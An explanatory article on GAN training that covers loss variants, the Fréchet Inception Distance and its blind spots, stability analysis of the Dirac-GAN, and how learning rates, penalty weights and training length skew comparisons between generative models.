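# Hyperparameter sensitivity in GAN training and the fair comparison of generative models

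## What is a GAN, and how is the quality of its output scored?

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a machine-learning model that learns to produce new examples resembling a collection of real ones, most often photographs. It consists of a generator network, which makes samples, and a discriminator network, which is trained to distinguish those samples from real data. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design, and researchers have since proposed many variants, usually claiming to improve on earlier ones. Those claims are hard to judge because the result of training a GAN depends heavily on values the user picks beforehand, so a new variant may score better only because its developers spent longer picking them.

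### The game between the two networks

The generator G starts from a list of random numbers z, drawn from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and turns it into a sample G(z), for instance an image. The discriminator D takes an image x and returns a number D(x) between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that x came from the real data. Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the contest as a single quantity:

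V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

E stands for an average, over real images in the first term and over random draws of z in the second. V is high when the discriminator gives real images values near 1 and generated images values near 0. Training adjusts the discriminator to raise V and the generator to lower it.

Training alternates between the discriminator and the generator for many thousands of rounds. In each round the computer takes a batch of real images and a batch of generated ones, works out how V would change with each of the discriminator's weights, and moves those weights a small step in the direction that raises V. It does this k times. Then it draws fresh noise and, leaving the discriminator fixed, moves the generator's weights one step in the direction that lowers V. Real images affect the generator's weights only through the discriminator. Goodfellow and colleagues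 limited the discriminator to k steps per round because, they argued, training it to completion each time would take too much computing and, with a finite set of images, would make it overfit, that is, fit the quirks of those particular images. They used k = 1, which takes the least computing.

For a fixed generator, the best possible discriminator returns p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_g(x)), where p_data and p_g are the probability densities of real and generated images. When the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, this ratio is ½ everywhere and V equals −log 4, about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that this is the lowest V any generator can reach against the best discriminator. Their proof that training reaches this minimum assumes that the networks can represent any function and that the discriminator reaches its optimum in every round, and neither is true in practice.

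A well-known failure in GAN training is mode collapse, in which the generator maps many different inputs z to the same few outputs. Its samples may look realistic but cover only a small part of the variety in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues called this "the Helvetica scenario" and warned that it results from updating the generator too much without updating the discriminator. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017) explained in *Wasserstein GAN* that this happens because a generator trained against a fixed discriminator gets its lowest loss by putting every sample on the few images the discriminator rates highest.

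### Four versions of the loss

A network's loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. In the original game, the discriminator's loss is −V, and the generator tries to reduce log(1 − D), where D is the probability the discriminator gives that a generated image is real. Goodfellow and colleagues also proposed −log D as the generator's loss, because training with log(1 − D) stalls early on. The discriminator computes D by converting a raw score into a number between 0 and 1. If D is 0.01, the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the raw score is only 0.01 in size, so the generator barely changes when its images are worst. The slope of −log D at the same point is 0.99 in size. The GAN that uses −log D is called the non-saturating GAN (NS GAN), and it is the usual baseline, the existing method with which researchers compare a new one.

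| Variant | Discriminator loss | Generator loss |
|---|---|---|
| NS GAN | −E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z)))] | −E[log D(G(z))] |
| WGAN | E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] | −E[D(G(z))] |
| WGAN-GP | E[D(G(z))] − E[D(x)] + λ E[(‖∇D(x̂)‖ − 1)²] | −E[D(G(z))] |
| Least-squares GAN | ½ E[(D(x) − 1)²] + ½ E[D(G(z))²] | ½ E[(D(G(z)) − 1)²] |

The Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) of Arjovsky and colleagues drops the logarithms and the squashing, so D(x) can be any number. The game approximates the Wasserstein distance, which is the least work needed to move the probability mass of one distribution onto the other, where work is mass times distance. In their motivating example, the real data lie along a vertical line and the generator produces a parallel line at a distance θ. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the lines approach each other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the original game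 minimizes when the discriminator is optimal, stays at log 2 until the lines coincide, so it gives the generator no slope to follow.

The approximation holds only if the discriminator's slope stays below a fixed limit. WGAN enforces this by clipping every discriminator weight to between −0.01 and 0.01 after each update, a method Arjovsky and colleagues themselves called "clearly terrible". *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) showed that clipping drives the discriminator towards very simple functions and makes its gradients explode or vanish unless the user tunes the clipping limit carefully. WGAN-GP, the method proposed in that paper, replaces clipping with a gradient penalty, an extra loss term that grows as the discriminator's slope ‖∇D(x̂)‖ departs from 1. It measures the slope at random points x̂ on straight lines between real and generated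 images, and a multiplier λ sets the penalty's weight.

Mao, Li and colleagues (2016) replaced the logarithmic loss with squared error in *Least Squares Generative Adversarial Networks*. Under the logarithmic loss, a generated image that already passes as real produces almost no loss, even if it lies far from any real image. Squared error still penalizes such an image, so training continues to adjust the generator. At a raw score of 3, for example, the generator's loss is about 0.05 in NS GAN and 2 in the least-squares version.

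### The settings a user must choose

A hyperparameter, or setting, is a value that the user chooses before training and that the model does not learn from data. Apart from the design of the networks themselves, anyone who trains a GAN has to fix at least these:

- Two learning rates, one per network, which scale the size of each update.
- Two momentum settings of Adam, the usual optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into weight changes). The first, β1, controls how long Adam averages past slopes, and β2 does the same for their squares. Gulrajani and colleagues used 0 and 0.9.
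- The number of discriminator steps per generator step: 1 in the original GAN, 5 in WGAN and WGAN-GP.
- The penalty weight, if the loss has a penalty. Gulrajani and colleagues kept λ at 10 throughout.
- The batch size, or number of images per update. Arjovsky and colleagues used 64.
- The training length.

Trying five values of each of these eight hyperparameters in every combination would take 390,625 training runs, so in practice people test a small fraction of the combinations.

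Published hyperparameter values do not always work for other models or datasets. In *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) argued for giving the generator and discriminator separate learning rates, but had to search for workable pairs in each experiment. For an early convolutional GAN on photographs of celebrities, they settled on a generator rate fifty times the discriminator's (0.0005 against 0.00001). For WGAN-GP on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the discriminator's rate was three times the generator's. The best runs of the convolutional GAN also varied in length, from 75,000 to 340,000 updates across four image sets.

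Two seemingly minor choices, the random seed and the checkpoint, can also change the result. The random seed is the number that determines a run's random draws, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one point in training, and researchers have to choose which one to score.

### Why the score has to come from samples

The classic way to compare generative models is by likelihood, the probability each model assigns to real examples held out from training. Nobody can compute this exactly for a GAN. The generator turns z into an image but gives no formula for the reverse, so finding the density at an image x would mean finding every z that leads to x. Arjovsky and colleagues pointed out a more basic problem, that the density may not exist. A color image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers. A generator that starts from 100 random numbers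 can reach only a surface of at most 100 dimensions within that space, and a real photograph will almost surely lie off it.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the GAN's likelihood indirectly, by placing a small Gaussian bump on each generated sample and measuring the resulting density at the test images. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the GAN scored 225 (standard error 2), against 214 for the best rival. On a set of faces it came second, with 2057 against 2110. They acknowledged that the estimate had fairly high variance and worked badly in high dimensions. In *Are GANs Created Equal?* (2017), Lucic, Kurach and colleagues reviewed later work that advised against ranking models this way, and noted that a model can have a high likelihood but produce poor images, or the reverse.

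Comparing GANs with other kinds of generative model requires a score that applies to all of them. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns to compress each example into a short random code and to rebuild the example from that code, and its training maximizes a lower bound on the likelihood. Diffusion models, which here include the closely related flow-matching models, turn noise into data over many small denoising steps. VAEs, diffusion models and GANs can all generate any number of samples, so a score computed from samples can be applied to all three.

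### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The score that most papers report is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017; lower is better. It starts from Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One feeds the real images through the classifier and, instead of its final verdict, records the 2,048 numbers that each image produces in the last pooling layer. These features respond to visual content more than to individual pixels. One then does the same with generated images, 50,000 of them in the original procedure, and computes the mean vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ of each set. With r for real and g for generated,

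FID = ‖μr − μg‖² + Tr(Σr + Σg − 2(ΣrΣg)^½)

where Tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. The first term compares the average image features, and the second compares how the features spread and vary together. If both sets of features followed Gaussian distributions, the formula would give exactly the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between them, a relative of the distance in WGAN that averages squared distances.

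With a single feature the formula becomes simple. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces it to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet, who asked how closely one can pair off draws from two distributions. The smallest average squared gap is (μ1 − μ2)² + σ1² + σ2² − 2ρσ1σ2, where ρ is the highest correlation that any pairing achieves. Two Gaussians allow a perfect correlation of 1, and the expression collapses to

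FID = (μ1 − μ2)² + (σ1 − σ2)²

Suppose the real data has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated data has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.6. The squared difference between the means is 0.5² = 0.25, and the squared difference between the standard deviations is 0.4² = 0.16. The FID is their sum, 0.41.

Heusel and colleagues tested FID by damaging face photographs in six ways, including blur, noise, black rectangles and mixing in unrelated images. FID rose steadily with the damage in all six tests. The Inception Score, an older measure, is high when the classifier labels each generated image confidently and the images together spread over many classes. On some of the tests it fluctuated, stayed flat or moved the wrong way. It is also computed without the real data, so a generator that makes one good image per class can get a perfect score. FID is worse for such a generator, and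 Lucic and colleagues found it very sensitive to missing classes.

### What FID misses

The worked example shows one weakness of the score. A generator with deviation 1.4 instead of 0.6 would also score 0.41, although it would produce too many outlandish samples rather than too little variety. So would a generator with the right spread and a mean that is off by 0.64. Vashist, Santhosh and colleagues (2026) give real cases of what a single number can hide in *The Fault in Our Metrics*. They measured realism by the average distance from each generated image to its nearest real one, and coverage by the average distance from each real image to its nearest generated one. Of two recent one-step image generators, Drifting-L had a better FID than iMF-XL/2 (1.24 against 1.48) but was worse on both distances. These measures also rely on a classifier-like network, so they don't settle which generator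 is better.

FID also compares only means and covariances. Vashist and colleagues drew two visibly different pentagons of points with the same mean and covariance, so the Fréchet distance between them is 0.

Copying the training data is the more serious problem for anyone comparing methods. Lucic and colleagues observed that a "memory GAN" that simply stored the training set would score perfectly. Vashist and colleagues tested something similar by scoring randomly chosen ImageNet training images as if a model had generated them. A set of 50,000, about 4% of the training data, got an FID of 0.85. StyleGAN-XL, the best GAN in their benchmark, scored worse, at 2.09. *On Training Sample Memorization* (2021) analyzed a large competition for generative models and found that almost all the entries the organizers removed involved intentional memorization of the training set.

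The same experiment gave an FID of 4.13 for 10,000 real images. Because the score is biased by the number of images, scores computed from different numbers are not comparable. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) sets out to reduce this bias. There is also evidence that FID is unfair to some families of model. *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023) found that it often ranks diffusion models below GANs whose images people mistook for real ones less often.

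On ImageNet, very low FID scores are no longer a good guide to image quality. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, report that real photographs from the validation set, which the reference statistics do not include, score 1.68. Many recent generators score around 1.5 or lower, yet people can still tell their images from real ones. Yang and colleagues also found a way to use FID as a training loss, which lowered a one-step generator's score to 0.72. Training against the features of newer networks instead produced better-looking images but a worse FID.

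## Why does GAN training depend so strongly on learning rates and loss weights?

Most machine-learning models train by lowering a single loss. If that loss is ½cθ², a gradient step with learning rate h replaces θ with (1 − hc)θ, so any h between 0 and 2/c moves θ closer to the minimum at 0. A smaller learning rate takes longer but reaches the same minimum. In a GAN, each network's loss depends on the other network's weights, so every discriminator update changes the loss function that the generator is trained to lower, and vice versa. A step that looked like an improvement may be in the wrong direction once the other network has changed, and no single quantity has to fall during training.

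*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces this problem to a two-parameter game that can be solved by hand.

### A GAN with two parameters

In their example, the Dirac-GAN, every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs the same number θ, so it is perfect when θ = 0. The discriminator gives a number x the raw score ψx, a straight line through zero with slope ψ. A high score marks a number as generated, the reverse of the convention in the original GAN. The discriminator's updates raise, and the generator's updates lower, the quantity

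L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

This is the original GAN's loss in another notation. The slope of f is f′(t) = 1/(1 + e^t), which equals ½ at t = 0. If both networks move at the same moment with learning rate h, one round of training is

θ ← θ − h f′(ψθ) ψ

ψ ← ψ + h f′(ψθ) θ

Suppose θ starts at 1, ψ starts at 0 and h is 1. The first five rounds go like this:

| Round | Generator θ | Discriminator ψ | Distance from (0, 0) |
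|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.12 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 0.52 | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 5 | −0.50 | 1.38 | 1.47 |

The discriminator's slope ψ pushes θ towards 0, but ψ keeps growing as long as θ is positive. The slope is therefore near its steepest when θ reaches 0, the correct value, so θ overshoots. ψ begins to fall only once θ is negative, and the same overshoot then happens in the other direction. At θ = 0 the update to ψ is zero whatever the value of ψ, so the discriminator doesn't flatten even when the generator is perfect, and any remaining slope pushes the generator away again.

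Would another learning rate work? Near the solution θ = ψ = 0, f′ is ½, and the Jacobian, a small matrix, records how the push on each parameter changes as θ and ψ change:

J = [[0, −½], [½, 0]]

The first row is for θ and the second for ψ. The eigenvalues of J solve λ² + ¼ = 0, so they are ±½i. The real part of an eigenvalue determines how fast the parameters approach the solution (if negative) or leave it (if positive), and the imaginary part determines how fast they circle it. Here the real part is zero. With infinitely small steps, θ and ψ circle the solution forever, and Mescheder and colleagues proved that θ² + ψ² stays constant from any starting point.

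A step of finite size follows the tangent to the circle, so it always lands outside the circle. One round multiplies the pair (θ, ψ) by I + hJ, where I is the identity matrix. The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 ± ih/2, and both have size √(1 + h²/4), which is more than 1 for every positive h. Near the solution, the distance from it grows by about 12% per round with h = 1. With h = 0.1 it grows by only 0.125% per round, but 1,000 rounds still multiply it by about 3.5. Lowering the learning rate therefore slows the outward spiral but cannot reverse it.

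In practice, GAN training usually alternates between updating the two networks. In the Dirac-GAN, this removes the spiral as long as h is at most 4, but Mescheder and colleagues found that the parameters then moved in stable cycles and showed no sign of converging. Taking five discriminator steps per generator step lowers that limit to about 1.8. The NS GAN generator loss helps a little more, because training does converge with infinitely small steps. However, the distance to the equilibrium shrinks only as one over the square root of the training time, so halving it requires four times as much training.

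### The penalty weight sets the largest usable learning rate

Mescheder and colleagues proposed a penalty that flattens the discriminator around real data. This is R1, (γ/2) E[‖∇D(x)‖²], averaged over real samples x. R2 is the same penalty averaged over generated samples. Both become (γ/2)ψ² in the Dirac-GAN, which adds −γψ to the push on ψ. The Jacobian turns into [[0, −½], [½, −γ]], with eigenvalues

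−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − ¼)

For any γ above 0 both real parts are negative, so training converges near the solution if the learning rate is small enough.

How small the learning rate h must be depends on γ. Simultaneous training converges when |1 + hλ| is below 1 for both eigenvalues λ. For γ up to 1, this means h < 4γ. For larger γ, both eigenvalues are real, and h must be below 2 divided by the larger of their absolute values. The limit on the learning rate is thus 0.4 at γ = 0.1, 4 at γ = 1 and about 0.2 at γ = 10. The next table gives the factor by which each round eventually multiplies the distance from the solution. Training converges if this factor is below 1 and diverges if it is above 1.

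| Penalty weight | h = 0.05 | h = 0.3 | h = 1 | h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 1.0003 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.80 |
| γ = 0.1 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.07 | 1.72 |
| γ = 1 | 0.975 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| γ = 10 | 0.999 | 1.99 | 8.97 | 28.9 |

A heavy penalty makes the term −γψ so strong that a moderate step overshoots, and it keeps the discriminator so flat that the generator gets almost no gradient. At γ = 10 the best learning rate is about 0.2, at the edge of stability, and each round removes only 0.5% of the distance to the solution, so halving that distance takes about 140 rounds. The light penalty, γ = 0.1, is just as slow at its best learning rate, because the parameters circle many times before they settle. At γ = 1 and h = 2, by contrast, the same approximation reaches the solution in two rounds.

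The learning rate and the penalty weight should therefore be tuned together. Someone who fixed γ at 10 and searched only over learning rates would settle on 0.2 and conclude that the model trains slowly. They would never try a rate ten times higher, because it makes training diverge at γ = 10. The same problem can distort comparisons between methods. At h = 0.3 the light penalty looks far better than the heavy one, which diverges, while at h = 0.05 the two are about equally slow. If two methods are compared at the same learning rate, the result may only reflect which of them suits that rate.

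### How far the toy result carries over

Those limits hold only when both networks update at the same time. If they take turns, the same calculation gives a largest usable learning rate of about 3.6 at γ = 0.1, 1.7 at γ = 1 and 0.2 at γ = 10. The best penalty weight may also differ, but the limit still depends on the penalty.

Researchers had already proved that GAN training without any penalty converges if it starts close enough to the solution, provided that the real and generated data both spread over the whole space. The data in the Dirac-GAN don't, and images probably don't either. They seem to lie on or near a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values, and then nothing stops the discriminator from sloping steeply in directions that lead off the surface. If the data lie close to such a surface but not exactly on it, the eigenvalues end up very close to the imaginary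 axis. Training can then converge in principle but may need impractically small learning rates.

Mescheder and colleagues also proved that R1 or R2 makes general GANs converge, but the proof requires training to start close enough to the solution, learning rates to be small enough, and the generator to be able to reproduce the data exactly. The proof therefore covers only the end of training and doesn't show whether a run will get that far. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) reports such failures on a test set of stacked digits, where training with R1 alone diverged early at penalty weights from 0.1 to 100 and became stable only with R2 added.

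A GAN method can also work better in practice than it does on the Dirac-GAN. WGAN-GP doesn't converge on this toy problem, because its penalty pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 even when the generator is already right. Yet people have used WGAN-GP successfully for years, and Mescheder and colleagues found that it trained well on CIFAR-10 with either one or five discriminator steps. They suggested that it may circle the solution tightly enough to produce good images, or may settle into a different kind of solution. The Dirac-GAN's discriminator is a straight line, but adding a quadratic term, to give ψ₁x² + ψ₂x, creates stable solutions without any penalty.

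Mescheder and colleagues' own comparison of penalties shows how tuning can affect a result. On four simple two-dimensional datasets, R1 and R2 did slightly better than training without a penalty. For every method, they tried two optimizers with four learning rates each and reported the best run. For the penalized methods they also tried three penalty weights, which gave them 24 runs to choose from instead of 8. WGAN-GP also had 24 runs and still did slightly worse than R1 and R2, so the number of runs can't explain all the differences between methods.

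### Separate learning rates for the two networks

Many people use the same learning rate for a GAN's generator and discriminator, as Hazimeh and Ponomareva (2023) noted in *Mind the (optimality) Gap*, where they proposed a scheduler that adjusts the discriminator's rate during training. Heusel and colleagues argued for different rates because a generator that changes slowly enough lets the discriminator nearly catch up, so the generator always learns from up-to-date feedback. If the generator changes too fast, the discriminator keeps facing new kinds of samples before it has learned anything useful about the previous ones.

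"GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule Converge to a Local Nash ..." first tested the effect of learning rates on the function (1 + x²)(100 − y²). One player changes x to lower the value, the other changes y to raise it, and the solution is x = y = 0. With a rate of 0.01 for both players, training fluctuated widely and diverged. With 0.001 for both, it converged. The fastest run used 0.0001 for x and 0.01 for y. Swapping those two rates also converged, but more slowly.

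Heusel and colleagues then trained real networks eight times with each choice of rates. Their best FIDs were:

| Model and images | Same rate for both | Separate rates |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional GAN, celebrity faces | 21.4 | 12.5 |
| Convolutional GAN, CIFAR-10 | 37.7 | 36.9 |
| Convolutional GAN, bedrooms | 70.4 | 57.5 |
| WGAN-GP, CIFAR-10 | 29.3 | 24.8 |
| WGAN-GP, bedrooms | 20.5 | 9.5 |

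(Their table also lists photographs of house numbers, with exactly the same two scores as the faces, which looks like a copying error.)

Separate learning rates for the generator and discriminator gave better scores in every comparison, and the scores varied less between runs. But these gains don't come only from separating the rates. A search over all pairs of rates includes the pairs where the two are equal, so it can't do worse than a search over equal rates on the same runs. With five candidate values, there are 25 pairs, of which 5 are equal. For WGAN-GP, Heusel and colleagues also cut the discriminator steps from five to one per generator step, which means each round takes less computation, and they compared the two versions by computing time. The table therefore doesn't show how much of the WGAN-GP improvement came from the rates and how much from this change.

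According to the theory, the discriminator should learn faster than the generator. It had the higher learning rate in the WGAN-GP runs, but in the convolutional GAN the generator had the higher rate on every dataset. Heusel and colleagues replied that a learning rate doesn't directly measure how much one network disturbs the other, so a generator with a higher rate may still disturb the discriminator only slightly. That may be right, but it means the theory doesn't give a ratio of learning rates that one could use without a search.

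Separate learning rates also don't make the Dirac-GAN converge. If the generator uses rate a and the discriminator rate b, the growth factor per round is √(1 + ab/4), so only the product of the rates matters and the parameters still spiral outward. Mescheder and colleagues tried separate rates and saw no sign of convergence. This doesn't contradict Heusel and colleagues' proof, which assumes that each generator has a best discriminator that changes smoothly as the generator does. In the Dirac-GAN, a steeper slope is always better unless θ is exactly 0, so there is no best discriminator. The proof also doesn't cover networks built from ReLU units, which are very common and have a sharp kink in their output at zero.

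### Momentum

Momentum speeds up ordinary training because past gradients usually point roughly the right way. When the parameters in a game circle the solution, the update direction from a few steps ago is tangent to the circle at an earlier point, so following it from the current point leads partly outward. Momentum therefore strengthens the spiral, which is a likely reason many GANs are trained with Adam's β1 set to 0.

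Huang and colleagues found that GAN training often fails without a small learning rate and zero momentum. They cite earlier work in which negative momentum, which subtracts part of the old direction, improved GAN training, but they didn't use it because the best negative value would be another setting that is hard to tune. Heusel and colleagues found that Adam's averaging considerably reduced mode collapse in their tests on handwritten digits. When Huang and colleagues set Adam's second setting, β2, to 0.999, a common choice for other kinds of model, their ImageNet runs became unstable.

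A learning rate that works for one network can be far too high for another. When Huang and colleagues removed the extra features of StyleGAN2, a widely used GAN design, they had to cut the learning rate from 0.0025 to 0.00005 because one of those features had rescaled the weights during training.

### The best penalty weight changes with the images

StyleGAN2 uses the NS GAN loss with an R1 penalty, so anyone who trains it has to choose γ. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2020), which adapted StyleGAN2 to small datasets, the best γ ranged from 0.01 to 10 depending on the dataset. It grew roughly in step with the image size, which led to a rule for a first guess:

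γ = 0.0002 · N / M

where N is the number of pixels and M the batch size. For images of 256 by 256 pixels and batches of 64, this gives about 0.2. For 1024 by 1024 pixels and batches of 32, it gives about 6.6.

We would expect the penalty weight γ to grow with N. Suppose we double the width and height of every image without adding detail, and the discriminator responds to the picture as before. Each old pixel becomes four pixels, each with a quarter of the old effect on the score. The squared slope, summed over pixels, falls to 4 × (¼)² = ¼ of its former value, so γ has to be four times larger to keep the penalty equally strong.

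Real images do gain detail at higher resolution, and datasets differ in other ways, so the rule is only a starting point. The StyleGAN3 paper, *Alias-Free Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), calls the best γ highly dependent on the dataset. Its experiments tried five values from 0.0002 to 0.005, a 25-fold range, for the rule's multiplier, which had been fixed at 0.0002. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021), whose models build on StyleGAN2, uses a γ of 1 at 256 by 256 pixels and 0.5 at 512 by 512, whereas the rule would have quadrupled γ if the batch size stayed the same.

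Huang and colleagues, who used R1 and R2 together on a different network, ended with a penalty weight of γ = 0.005 on CIFAR-10 and γ = 15 on face photographs at 256 by 256 pixels. For the same faces at 64 by 64 pixels, with the same batch size and learning rates, they used γ = 0.2, so the weight rose by a factor of 75 for 16 times as many pixels. They also started each run with a penalty ten times stronger than the final one and reduced it over the early part of training, so they had to choose a starting value and a schedule as well.

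This matters for comparisons because baselines often keep the settings of an earlier paper. *Differentiable Augmentation for Data-Efficient GAN Training* (2020) proposes a way of altering images during training to prevent overfitting. Lowering γ from 10 to 0.1 significantly improved its StyleGAN2 baseline on the small CIFAR images. If the baseline had kept γ at 10, the paper would have reported a larger gain for its own method, partly because of the badly chosen γ.

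The limited-data paper's advice on learning rates fits the Dirac-GAN well. The paper's grid search showed that the best learning rate is generally the highest one that keeps training stable, and that larger batches allow a slightly higher rate. Since the highest stable rate depends on γ, changing the dataset can shift the best values of both γ and the learning rate.

### A large search in particle physics

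The clearest ranking of GAN settings by importance comes from outside image generation. Dumont, Ju and Mueller (2022), in *Hyperparameter Optimization of Generative Adversarial Network Models for High-Energy Physics Simulations*, trained small GANs to imitate the slow simulations that physicists use to interpret data from the Large Hadron Collider. In the first task the GAN produced the angles at which a decaying particle cluster sends out two pions, and in the second, the motion of two muons from another kind of decay.

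The study varied six settings: the two learning rates, the batch size, the width of each network and the number of random inputs to the generator. It used three search methods and ran each one 20 times, with about 100 combinations per search, or about 2,000 per method. Each combination was trained five times from different starting weights, for 20 passes through the data. The score for a combination was the average Wasserstein distance between generated and simulated results, taken at the best point of each run.

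In both tasks, the generator's learning rate mattered most, and lower values gave better scores. No other setting had such a clear effect, and good and bad scores occurred across almost the whole range of each. Dumont and colleagues suggested that the other settings may matter less as long as the generator's learning rate is small.

They then took the best model from the first task and varied only that learning rate, from 0.0000001 to 0.001. The best results lay between about 0.000001 and 0.0001. With only 20 passes through the data, the good range was narrower, about 0.00001 to 0.0001, and it widened as training got longer. A slightly wrong learning rate therefore hurts results more in a short run than in a long one, which is a problem for anyone who tunes with short runs to save time.

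A second, narrower search with up to 1,000 passes produced the final models. The discriminator's learning rate was 600 times the generator's for the pions (0.0024 against 0.000004), while the generator's was 19 times the discriminator's for the muons (0.000095 against 0.000005). The network with the higher learning rate differed between tasks, as it had for Heusel and colleagues.

The range searched affects how important a setting looks. The first search included generator rates up to 0.01, about a hundred times higher than the rates that worked best, so it was bound to contain many failures caused by that one setting. Dumont and colleagues also plotted each setting on its own, which can't show an interaction like the one between h and γ in the Dirac-GAN, and their networks had no gradient penalty. Each network had only two layers, and the generator produced a few physical quantities, whereas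 an image model produces thousands of pixels. The result is good evidence that a GAN can be far more sensitive to one learning rate than to the size of its networks, but it doesn't show that this holds for image GANs.

Even for networks this small, a single tuning search on the pion task would have taken about a week without parallel computing. It took three hours on up to 80 graphics processors.

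### Weights on extra losses

Many GANs add further terms to the loss of one or both networks, each with its own weight. With plain gradient steps, doubling a network's entire loss has the same effect as doubling its learning rate. Adam cancels most of that overall scale, so the ratio between the terms matters more. It determines how much of each update goes toward the adversarial objective and how much toward the added terms.

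Domain adaptation, which is related to image generation, illustrates the trade-off in choosing a loss weight. A model learns from labeled examples of one kind, such as photographs, and must work on unlabeled examples of another, such as drawings. Part of the network turns each example into a list of features, and a discriminator learns to tell from the features which kind of example they came from. The total loss is the label error minus λ times the discriminator's error. If λ is very small, the discriminator may still be able to tell the two kinds apart, and what the model learned on photographs may not work on drawings. Raising λ makes the two sets of features more alike but gives less relative weight to getting the labels right. Hazimeh and Ponomareva point out that the discriminator's ideal loss also changes with λ, so λ affects both what training aims for and how it gets there.

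A typical case for image GANs is *Feature Statistics Mixing Regularization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021), which adds a term to the discriminator's loss so that its output depends less on an image's style, such as colors and textures. The term's weight was 0.05 for a set of face photographs and 1 for every other dataset, a twentyfold difference.

StyleGAN2 also has an extra term on the generator, the path length penalty, which encourages steps of equal size in the generator's input to cause changes of equal size in the image. Its weight is 2 in the ensembling paper and 0.5 in one StyleGAN3 experiment. The data augmentation paper drops the term because it didn't improve FID. That paper also compares its method with consistency regularization, an older technique that penalizes the discriminator when its output changes after a slight change to an image, and it keeps the recommended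 weight of 10. Reusing a published weight saves computing time and avoids the suspicion of deliberately mistuning a competing method, but if the best weight can differ twentyfold between datasets, the published value may suit the new dataset poorly and make the competing method look worse than it is.

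## How do training length and the choice of checkpoint change the reported score?

A GAN's FID changes during training even when its learning rates and loss weights are fixed, so the reported score depends on when developers stop training and which checkpoint they score. If these decisions differ between two papers, one method can look several points better than the other for that reason alone.

### The same model at different lengths

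Huang and colleagues report two FID scores for StyleGAN2 on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 face photographs, at 256 by 256 pixels. The score is 7.52 in their ablation, a series of runs that change the design one piece at a time, and 3.78 in the table that compares their final model with published ones. They stopped every ablation run once the discriminator had processed 5 million real images, about 71 passes through the photographs.

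The two figures may differ for reasons other than training length. The ablation used the lighter version of StyleGAN2 from *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, whereas the table credits the original StyleGAN2 paper. That probably matters little, because the lighter version matched the original's quality on these photographs. Image preparation can matter more. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, a StyleGAN2 model with a published FID of 4.30 on these faces scored 5.30, entirely because of the filter used to shrink the photographs. Even a full point would leave most of the 3.74 gap unexplained. The short run is the most likely cause, although the table of published scores doesn't list training lengths.

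Five million images is a short training run for this family of models. The original StyleGAN paper, *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), lengthened training from 12 million to 25 million images because FID was still slowly falling, and it used up to 70 million on other datasets. As FID improved with the extra training, a separate measure of how smoothly the image changes with the generator's input slowly got worse.

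The FID of R3GAN, the new model in Huang and colleagues' paper, also fell steeply with longer training. The table below adds StyleNAT, a generator from *Efficient Image Generation with Variadic Attention Heads* (2022).

| Model on FFHQ, 256 by 256 pixels | Training images shown | FID |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2, ablation | 5 million | 7.52 |
| R3GAN, ablation | 5 million | 7.05 |
| StyleNAT | 60.2 million | 2.05 |
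| R3GAN, final | 200 million | 2.75 |

Only the first two rows compare models at the same training length, and there R3GAN leads StyleGAN2 by 0.47. Its lead is 1.03 in the table of published models, where it trained for 200 million images with its own tuned settings. The smaller lead isn't necessarily more accurate, because R3GAN mostly ran with settings inherited from StyleGAN2 in the ablation, which may have held it back, and a score after 5 million images reflects how fast a model learns more than how good it eventually gets.

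A second pair of scores shows how easily one can credit training length with too much. The NS GAN has an FID of 58.5 on CIFAR-10 in the 2018 version of the study by Lucic and colleagues, who trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). It has 42.1 in the 2023 study by Hazimeh and Ponomareva, who trained it for 500. Five times the training seems to explain the gap, but the batch size differed too:

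- 2018: 100 epochs × 50,000 images ÷ 64 per batch = 78,125 batches
- 2023: 500 epochs × 40,000 images ÷ 256 per batch = 78,125 batches

The first line assumes the usual CIFAR-10 training set of 50,000 images, but Hazimeh and Ponomareva held back 10,000 of those for validation. The later model saw four times as many images in the same number of batches. It also had a different network, with dropout in the discriminator, and its generator took 128 random numbers as input instead of 64. These two studies therefore can't show how much of the NS GAN's 16-point improvement came from longer training. The WGAN improved by only about 5 points, from 55.2 to 49.9, so it scored better than the NS GAN in the first study and worse in the second.

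Training runs have since become much longer. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 model for 5,000 epochs, or 250 million images, which took four days on eight GPUs.

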